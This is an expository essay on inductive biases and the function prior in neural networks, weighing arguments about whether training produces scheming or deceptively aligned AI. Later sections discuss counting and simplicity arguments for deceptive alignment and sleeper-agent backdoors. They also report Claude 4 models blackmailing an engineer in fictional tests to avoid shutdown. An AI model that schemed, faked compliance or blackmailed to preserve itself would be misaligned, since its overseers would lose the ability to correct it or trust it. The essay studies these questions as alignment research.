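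Predictions based on such simple statistics are often wrong for ordinary photographs, so a network that has learned them still has error to reduce. But if a simple cue is always right in training, little error remains to push the network towards a different rule.

The untrained network may determine the order in which a network learns statistics of the data. Belrose and colleagues write the loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistics. The first-order term depends on averages, the second on correlations between pairs of inputs, and so on. If the untrained network's output varies smoothly, the higher-order terms start out very small, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more through the lower-order ones. Teney and colleagues found that common architectures produce outputs that are smooth in this sense without any gradient descent. The argument is a heuristic for which statistics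 a network learns first, and it doesn't predict which rule the network keeps.

### Rules that can be written as formulas

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) built a network that lets researchers follow a rule from the prior through training. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or +1. Each hidden unit checks a condition such as "x₁ and not x₂", and the network outputs 1 if any condition holds (or, in half of the random draws, if none does). Researchers can therefore read its weights as a logical formula. A function's complexity is the number of terms in its shortest such formula. For example, "x₁ and not x₂, or x₃" has three terms.

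In a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that 100 million random draws of a four-input network produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions were the most common, and parity functions were much rarer than other functions of the same complexity.

The thesis then uses seven inputs and trains the network on up to 96 of the 128 possible input strings. The targets include parities of the first k inputs, which require the network to learn that the other inputs don't matter. The main training method proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them without using gradients. In the long run, it visits weight settings that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability. This experiment isolates the prior better than any other in this group.

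The network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but it never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. On the parity of all seven inputs, more training data lowered its test accuracy. The likely reason is that each test string has seven neighbours (strings that differ from it in one bit), and all of them have the opposite label. With 96 training strings, about five of those neighbours are in the training set on average, so a network that gives similar strings the same label will be wrong nearly every time.

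Adding weight decay, which penalizes nonzero weights, changed which rule the network learned. On the parity of four inputs, test accuracy rose from 89% to 100%, and the hidden units exactly matched the eight conditions in the shortest formula. In this model, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of a function with complexity K by roughly e^(−λK). Two training recipes can therefore favour different rules even with the same prior and data. A greedy search that resembles SGD gave similar learning curves. However, the exact match between weights and formulas would not carry over to ordinary networks, because this network is very small and its weights can take only three values.

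### Reliable cues that are hard to learn

Paren's experiments used fully connected networks and small transformers. Each cue had its own block of bits and was the parity of a hidden half of them. Longer blocks made a cue harder to learn, and random errors made it less reliable, so difficulty and reliability could vary separately.

One training set had five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and one hard cue that was always right. A majority vote of the easy cues would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fit the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the hard cue once its block had 10 or more bits. When the easy cues had only two bits each, this threshold rose to 14 bits.

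Another experiment had only two cues. One was 8 bits long and right 85% of the time, and the other varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better cue in every case. Hermann and Lampinen had trained on 256 examples, so the preference for an easier but less reliable cue may partly reflect a shortage of data. More data can't help when both cues are always right, because no example distinguishes them.

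A network may also fail to learn a rule because training was too short. With a single 18-bit cue and 10,000 training steps, the transformer scored 76% on test data after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50% after training on 80,000. Its accuracy on the larger training set was also low, at 51%. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer trained on 80,000 examples reached 100%.

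On noisy parity, transformers did better than fully connected networks when cues were unreliable, but worse when cues were long. Paren warns against treating this as a direct comparison, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a different learning rate and regularization. None of these experiments measured the untrained networks.

Noise in the inputs can also make the data favour a simpler rule than the true one. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped and tested whether they learned the rule for clean strings. The transformers succeeded on selected parity and majority rules but usually failed on random functions of a few bits. For these functions, the rule that best predicts the labels of noisy strings is typically simpler than the true rule, in that it is less sensitive to its inputs. The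 failure therefore can't be attributed to the transformer's simplicity bias alone.

### Architectures tuned to a task

Changing the architecture might make a network favour the right rule instead of the wrong one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) describes a way to learn the activation function from data. For image classification, the best learned functions were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. For tables of data, numerical prediction, grokking and tasks with misleading shortcuts, functions that favour more complex rules did better.

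Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied this idea to transformers. They replaced the activation functions, and in some versions part of the attention calculation, with adjustable curves. They trained several networks at once, with different seeds but the same curves, and adjusted the curves on data not used to train the weights. Then they froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

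On addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. On some tasks, standard transformers varied enormously between seeds, and the new curves removed this variation. How much the seed matters therefore depends both on the task and on how well the architecture suits it.

Curves tuned for one algorithmic task mostly didn't help on others, where many did worse than the standard design. On a set of children's stories, tuning changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Curves tuned on one body of text or code also worked about equally well on others. Standard transformers therefore seem better suited to language than to arithmetic, at least at the small scale tested. Since the comparison kept the data and training method the same, the differences come from the architecture. But the curves stay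 in place throughout training, so they could work by changing the prior, the gradients or both.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened the simplicity bias of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models already trained to match images with text. They did this by smoothing the activation functions or scaling down the normalization layers. They measured the bias by dividing a model's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its sensitivity to fine ones. In one fine-tuned model, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

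After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias tended to be more accurate on images from unfamiliar sources but less resistant to attacks that alter an image to fool a particular model. The best strength for the bias therefore depends on the test, even among image tasks. Because the models had already learned from a huge collection of images, these results don't isolate what the untrained network preferred.

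### Agents that pursue a different goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its policy is a network that uses the agent's observations to assign a probability to each possible action. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Here too, several goals may fit the same rewards.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

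An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, according to the paper.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- An agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
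- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, collected far more keys than it needed once they were plentiful.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler, more favoured by the network's inductive biases, or rewarded more often than the intended goal. The paper cites work on the parameter-function map as one possible reason, but it does not test any untrained policies. In CoinRun, moving right is useful throughout the level, even when no coin is in view, so training would reinforce it often even if the untrained network had no preference between moving right and reaching the coin.

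The agent's critic, a second component that estimates future reward and helps train the policy, learned yet another goal. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest. Two parts of one system can therefore learn different goals from the same experience.

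In CoinRun, modest amounts of contrary evidence could overcome whatever preference the untrained networks had. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze agent changed less readily, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

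### Red or green

The choice between the yellow gem and the red line looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained more than 1,000 agents.

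Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. The researchers propose that some agents had learned to look for the object in the red channel and others in the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel can see a green line and a yellow gem, but not a red line.

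When the backgrounds were plain black instead of textured, roughly half the agents chose red lines and half chose green. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly an agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

With the usual random initialization, untrained networks have no average preference between the red and green channels, just as they have none between the "cat" and "dog" outputs. A consistent preference across seeds must therefore come from the images. The effect of changing the background fits this, since the original textures were unevenly distributed across the channels. We can't use symmetry to predict whether networks will prefer colour or shape, because the architecture treats the two differently.

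The even split doesn't prove that the starting weights determine which rule an agent learns, either. In these experiments, the seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so agents differed in both. Training several sets of starting weights on the same mazes, and one set of starting weights on several sets of mazes, would separate the two influences.

Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Someone who trained only a few agents would probably never have seen this.

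### What an untrained agent does first

The starting weights can also affect what an agent learns by changing the data it gathers. A classifier sees the same training examples whatever it predicts, but an agent learns only about the rewards it reaches, and its first actions depend on an untrained policy.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with identical rewards five steps to the left and five steps to the right. If it moves right with probability p at each step, it reaches the right-hand reward first with probability

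1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁵)

This is 50% when p is 0.5, 88% when p is 0.6 and 99% when p is 0.7. Training then makes the successful moves more likely, so the initial bias grows. A biased classifier still sees labels from the class it neglects, and these correct its bias, but this agent may never find the reward on the left, in which case nothing corrects it.

The random seed would normally determine which action the agent favours, just as it determines which class a classifier favours. But the design of the controls can add a preference that all seeds share. For example, 11 of the maze environment's 15 actions do nothing, so a policy that chose every action equally often would stand still 73% of the time.

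The most extensive evidence that initial policies matter comes from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), for which Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on simulated movement tasks. They found that the initial policy had a surprisingly large effect on performance, and they recommend making the starting weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes. But they measured how well agents learned a given task, not which of several goals the agents acquired.

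The coloured-line experiments provide little evidence about this mechanism. Only one object gave a reward in training, and agents acting at random reached a goal after 96 steps on average, well within the 500-step limit. A direct test would offer two equally good rewards, keep the training levels the same, and adjust the untrained policy's last layer so that it favours one reward or the other.

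## What the function prior implies for the goals of AI systems

None of the experiments on game-playing agents measured which goals, if any, the untrained networks favoured. Researchers have still used findings about the function prior to predict the goals of much more capable systems, because behaviour in training may be weak evidence of those goals. If a scheming model and a model with the intended goal behave the same way in training, inductive bias determines which of them training produces.

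### When training forgets its path

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that scheming, or "deceptive alignment", is the default outcome. The argument assumes that developers train on situations so varied that a model can only do well if it fully understands what they want. For the coin-seeking agent, they would keep moving the coin. Three kinds of model could still do perfectly:

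- An internally aligned model has exactly the intended goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and complies so that training will leave that goal alone.

Which kind emerges may depend on path dependence, meaning how much the final model depends on what happens during training. Hubinger cited evidence for high path dependence from copies of the language model BERT, which sometimes generalized in completely different ways after fine-tuning on the same data, and from repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which can succeed or fail by chance. He also cited evidence for low path dependence. Networks that grok arithmetic all seem to arrive at the same algorithm, and Mingard and colleagues found that SGD picks a given function about as often as random sampling does. Hubinger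 leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things matters. A model starts with rough goals, such as "go right", and learns about the world, including the fact that it is in training. Perfecting the goals brings diminishing returns, so the model probably comes to understand its training while its goals are still faulty. Correcting a faulty goal would then take many small steps, while extending it into the distant future would take only one, after which the model can work out that it should comply with training for now. This argument relies on the assumption that gradient descent can make a goal long-term in a single easy change, and barely uses the function prior.

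The function prior matters more if path dependence is low. Hubinger then expects training to find the simplest algorithm that fits, meaning the one with the shortest code. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in the goal. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a precise description of where to look it up. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including a simple one such as collecting gold coins forever. Its advantage in simplicity grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

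A preference for fast algorithms would instead disfavor deceptive models, because they need extra reasoning to get from their own goals to compliance. Hubinger doubts this will help much. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test performance, so developers have good reason to build larger models, which have the capacity for the extra reasoning.

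Hubinger measures the problem in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a deceptive model. At 10 bits the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and developers might overcome them with modest changes to training. At 10,000 bits they might have to redesign training altogether. In the talk, Hubinger does not estimate the actual number.

Training may not follow the function prior even if path dependence is low. Gradient training of the two-input unit always ends at "x₁ or x₂" if it continues long enough, whatever path it takes. But a prediction based only on the prior would give that function a probability of one half.

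### How much simplicity a schemer gains

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the simplicity argument from the counting argument. The strict counting argument is that many goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Since there are more possible schemers, we should expect training to produce one. This argument does not require any individual schemer to be simple.

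In discussing the simplicity argument, Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity", Hubinger's measure, is the length of the program that results from rewriting a network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, so it depends on the language. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. It doesn't depend on a programming language, but it is hard to measure. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable, since simplicity then explains nothing.

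SGD might favour simple goals for two reasons. The first, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, is that using fewer weights for a goal leaves more for earning reward. The second comes from Mingard's work on the function prior, which suggests that random weights favour simple functions before any reward is involved. Carlsmith suspects that Mingard's upper bound on P(f), the probability that random weights produce a function f, is nearly trivial, because any distribution allows short codes for its most probable outcomes. This criticism is weaker for a neural network, because the network itself has a short description. Carlsmith accepts that the sampling results are more substantial, because they measure complexity by compression.

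The report then estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer doesn't save those weights, because it must also understand honesty to pass for honest. It can save only on the weights used to point to a concept and make it the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, the simplest possible goal saves about 50 weights out of a trillion.

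Whether that saving is small depends on why simplicity matters. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if P(f) falls as 2^(−K), a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as probable. Even if the exponent is halved, it is about 34 million times as probable. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. The estimate is therefore a good answer to the argument from capacity, but not to the view that training follows a steep prior. It is also uncertain how many bits of prior probability one weight is worth.

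Carlsmith raises other doubts that apply to both versions. Reasoning about when to comply and when to defect might take up weights, which could cancel out the weights saved by having a simpler goal. Strong selection for simplicity would also have an odd result. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. If the reply is that goals related to training are easier for the model to adopt, the intended goal would have the same advantage, because it is also related to training.

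A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world because the world has simple regularities. Unless there are objective moral truths, no similar fact makes a simple goal more correct than a complicated one. A simplicity bias could still extend from beliefs to goals, but someone would have to show that it does.

### The same count predicts overfitting

Counting possibilities has a poor record in machine learning. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. After training on 992 examples, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit them, and nearly all of these are wrong on almost every other pair. By this count, the network should memorize its examples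 and learn nothing about addition, but in practice such networks do learn to add.

Networks generalize even though they can also represent functions that don't. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other data. These networks had test accuracies below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD in the same region of weight space reached 98.5%.

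Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle's answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities are "schemes" and "does not scheme", the probability of scheming is one half, but if every conceivable goal counts as a separate possibility, it is close to 1. Belrose and Pope extend the objection to Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument, which says only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

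In a reply posted beneath the essay, Carlsmith argues that the fact that SGD avoids overfitting shows that it favors some kinds of model, but not whether schemers are among them. He compares this to guessing where a man named Bob ate in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it seems reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a substantial probability. If Bob also went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, that shows he has preferences, but this is little evidence about his taste in food. If SGD's preference is for simplicity, the question is again whether schemers have simpler goals.

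The sampling experiments support part of each position. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of functions in a class is useless by itself, since the average probability per function can differ between classes by dozens of orders of magnitude. But a large enough number of functions can still outweigh a low average probability, as happens with complex functions when the simplicity bias is weak. Nobody has estimated the number or the average probability of the functions that correspond to schemers.

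### Sudden changes of behaviour

Belrose and Pope also argue that what is known about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to behave well for a long time and then turn on its developers when subtle cues suggest it can succeed.

Random wide ReLU networks are robust to random changes in their inputs, but a few well-chosen bit flips are enough to change their output, and a schemer would respond to a specific cue rather than a random change. A function that makes a rare exception is also not necessarily improbable. For example, a single random unit without a threshold term is as likely to output 1 on exactly one input as on none.

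The argument is weaker still for trained language models. Adding "not" to a request completely changes what counts as a good answer, and models have learned to respond to it. Two situations that look similar as text can also be far apart in a trained model's internal vectors, so behaviour that changes sharply with the text might change only gradually with the vectors that the later layers receive. A model that can tell a test from real use would already have vectors for the two that are far apart. The bias towards smooth functions might still make defecting harder to learn, but experiments on untrained networks don't show by how much.

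### Counting functions or programs

Hubinger, also replying beneath Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that they should count programs, written as endless strings of random bits, instead of functions. A short program uses only the first few bits, and the rest can be anything. A program that memorizes its training examples needs many more bits to be exactly right. Counted this way, far more strings generalize than memorize, so the parody fails. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem relies on a similar effect, with unused weights in place of unused bits.

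Hubinger then applies the same count to goals. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify the simplest aligned goal, 20 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and another 15 bits to specify a particular long-term goal.

| What the string has to specify | Bits | Share of random strings |
|---|---|---|
| The aligned goal | 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| One particular long-term goal | 35 | 1 in 34 billion |
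| Any long-term goal at all | 20 | 1 in 1 million |

The aligned goal is 32 times as probable as any one deceptive goal. But there are 2¹⁵ (32,768) deceptive goals, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the aligned goal. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If specifying "long-term" took 40 bits instead of 20, the aligned goal would be 1,024 times as probable as all the deceptive goals together. The count also assumes that almost any way of filling in the remaining bits gives a goal that would motivate compliance in training.

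Belrose replied that there is no reason to expect reasoning about random programs to apply to neural networks. Belrose might agree that scheming could follow if deep learning worked like an ideal search over all programs, but took this as a sign that the comparison is wrong. Hubinger defended the comparison as a first approximation that at least prevents counting errors, and acknowledged that real networks have other biases too.

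Hubinger considered experiments more informative than either count and pointed to *Sleeper Agents*, which trained hidden bad behaviour into language models and found that further training removed it from small models but not from large ones. Another participant objected that this was very weak evidence about whether such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers had put it there. Hubinger agreed that the study was evidence but not definitive.

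The chance that training produces a given kind of model should be estimated from the share of weight space that kind occupies under the distribution of starting weights, corrected for any bias SGD adds. Counting functions or programs does not measure this share. A function with a short program can still have a small share, as parity does.

### Motivations as the result of selection

The behavioral selection model, which dates from December 2025, gives reward a larger role. It describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. For a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing an automated grader, three kinds of motivation would do as well as possible:

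- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence.
- Schemers want something that influence would later help them get, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, that together earn full reward.

The intended motivation does slightly worse than all three whenever the reward is flawed. For example, if some tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about writing correct code will fail them.

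In the model, this process resembles Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence and "implicit priors" as the starting point. If two motivations produce the same behaviour in training, they receive the same evidence, so their relative odds remain those set by the priors. Different priors favour different motivations. There are more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers. A prior towards speed favours fitness-seekers, because they can skip the reasoning that connects a distant goal to the present task, and it favours narrow drives even more. A schemer that spends long enough only pursuing reward might also lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

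As with the earlier arguments, we can learn little from the number of possible goals without knowing how probable each one is under the prior of actual networks. A single reward-seeking motivation might take up more weight space than thousands of long-term goals combined. The selection part of the model is better supported, because developers can observe which behaviour their rewards favour.

Priors also matter because training stops long before selection is complete. A model can finish reinforcement learning without discovering a trick that would have earned more reward, so training never strengthens it. A 2026 clarification added that the selection model leaves out reflection. A capable system might change its own motivations by thinking about them, or pick up new ones from other AI systems while in use, and this could matter more than anything that happens in training.

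### From bit strings to goals

The evidence for a simplicity bias is strongest for functions on seven bits. Extending it to goals requires several assumptions, the first being that the bias stays as strong in far larger systems. Even in the simplified calculation for seven bits, the odds turned against a simple target when probability fell slightly more slowly with complexity. Nobody has measured how fast probability falls for a language model, or for any function complex enough to describe pursuing a goal.

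P(f) also depends on which inputs researchers use to define a function. They identify an image classifier's function by its outputs on a fixed set of test cases. If they did the same for an AI assistant, and the test cases resembled training, a schemer and an honest model would count as the same function and have the same P(f). To compare the two, researchers would need to include inputs on which a schemer would defect, and those are hard to identify before a model has defected.

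The next assumption is that simple functions correspond to short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a close link for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, have unlimited working memory and store each weight with fixed precision. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute it approaches

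K / log₂K

as K grows. If all nonzero weights have the smallest allowed size, this total is simply their number. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights, ignoring lower-order corrections. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight in the network also carries information.

This result gives the simplicity argument some support, but it concerns the smallest weights that compute a function, not how often random weights compute it. Weight decay pushes towards small weights during training, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the smallest solution. Musat also thinks common distributions over weights, such as a bell curve, are unlikely to match the corresponding distribution over programs. So even if trained networks do favour short programs, the reason might be the training method rather than the function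 prior.

*From SLT to AIT* leaves the same question open, though it proves something useful about inputs unlike those in training. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over network weights and updates after every example. The learner's total error, in bits, is at most the error of any chosen reference network, plus a small tolerance for each example, plus

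log₂(volume of all weights / volume of weights that closely match the reference network)

The bound holds for examples from any source, even if the source changes without warning. If some network predicts everything perfectly and the last term is 1,000 bits, the learner can give the correct answer a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, apart from the tolerance. That is reassuring for many purposes, but the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur, and it requires the learner to see the correct answer after each one. It was not meant to cover a model that defects only when nobody can correct it.

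The last assumption is that if a goal can be written as a short program, a model with that goal is probable. Hubinger imagines the network holding its goal in a separate place, where it could be swapped without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces networks like this, because specialized methods for a particular task usually need fewer resources than machinery that could serve any goal. They regard goals as descriptions of a model's behaviour rather than as parts inside it.

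Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system contains an explicit objective, but it would not plot to abolish lawsuits. Given enough proposals, it would more likely pick plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Carlsmith replies that people do represent goals explicitly, as when someone books a flight to get to New York, and that AI systems trained on long tasks may come to do the same. If they do, the length of the goal's description could matter, though it would be only one part of the whole model's complexity.

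### The pretrained model as the prior

Language model training has two main stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches a model to predict a very large body of text. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and carry out tasks. Hubinger expected pretraining alone to be fairly safe, because predicting text is a simple goal, and worried more about later training on complicated goals such as human approval. The simplicity argument is therefore mainly about post-training, which does not start from random weights.

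Many developers make the influence of the starting point explicit. They reward good responses but penalize the model for moving too far from the probabilities it started with. As Belrose and Pope note, this is equivalent to Bayesian inference with the starting model as the prior. The ideal result gives a response y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model chooses between two responses and gives the better one a probability of 1%. If its reward is higher by 2β, its probability rises to about 7%. It takes a difference of 4.6β to reach 50%. A response that starts at one in a billion would need 20.7β.

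These starting probabilities come overwhelmingly from text. An untrained model gives tokens roughly similar probabilities whether they belong to a threat or an apology, and it has no concept of an AI assistant. The function prior may still have influenced what the model learned from the text, but any effect on the finished system's goals would have to pass through pretraining. Measurements on random networks are therefore a poor guide to what post-training will bring out.

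### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from finetuning. They studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement familiar from psychology. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate for some purpose, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

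They chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose standard fine-tuned versions have opposite biases on some tests. For example, on a test of the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. They then fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases.

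The fine-tuned models mostly stayed close to the pretrained model. The table compares ways of dividing the fine-tuned models into two groups. For each, it gives the average distance between their lists of 32 scores, and a silhouette score, which would be 1 if the groups were perfectly separate.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
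| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

A clustering method given detailed scores for each scenario, but not the models' origins, grouped the models by the pretrained model they came from, with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

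Pretraining clearly explains more than fine-tuning in this comparison, but neither explains much. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and the silhouette score was low, at 0.104. The random seed also made a noticeable difference. Bias scores averaged over three seeds had correlations of just 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models. The researchers also used LoRA instead of training all the weights, which may have limited how much fine-tuning could change the models.

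More importantly for the function prior, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and random starting weights as well as in training text. The results show that much of what fine-tuning brings out was in place before fine-tuning began. But because "pretraining" in this study includes all of these differences, the results don't show whether it came from the text or from the network. Pretraining two architectures on two bodies of text, in all four combinations, would separate these influences but would be much more expensive.

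### How far alignment training carries

Developers have since found that they can change what a model falls back on. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the problem was mainly a gap in the safety training. This training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when a model had to act on its own with tools, it reverted to what they call its pretraining prior. In effect, it continued a dramatic story about an AI in the way such stories usually go. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

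Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples took the same actions but also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% after training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Matching that result with scenarios similar to the tests took about 85 million tokens.

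The advice data also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of automated audits. Training on test-like scenarios did not, so the data that looked most relevant generalized least. The same low score on one test can therefore come from a general change or a narrow one, which matters for any argument that a model's good behaviour in training shows what it will do elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the prior more directly by training a base model on additional text. This text included documents describing the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, and stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories concerned the situations in the tests. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement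 learning.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed preference for simple goals dominates the outcome. The architecture and initial random weights were the same in each comparison, yet a modest amount of extra text changed what the model did in unfamiliar situations. However, the experiments measured visible misbehaviour in models that mostly did not hide it. A capable schemer that recognized the tests would pass them with or without the extra text. The reinforcement learning in these experiments also rewarded harmless behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns more reward.
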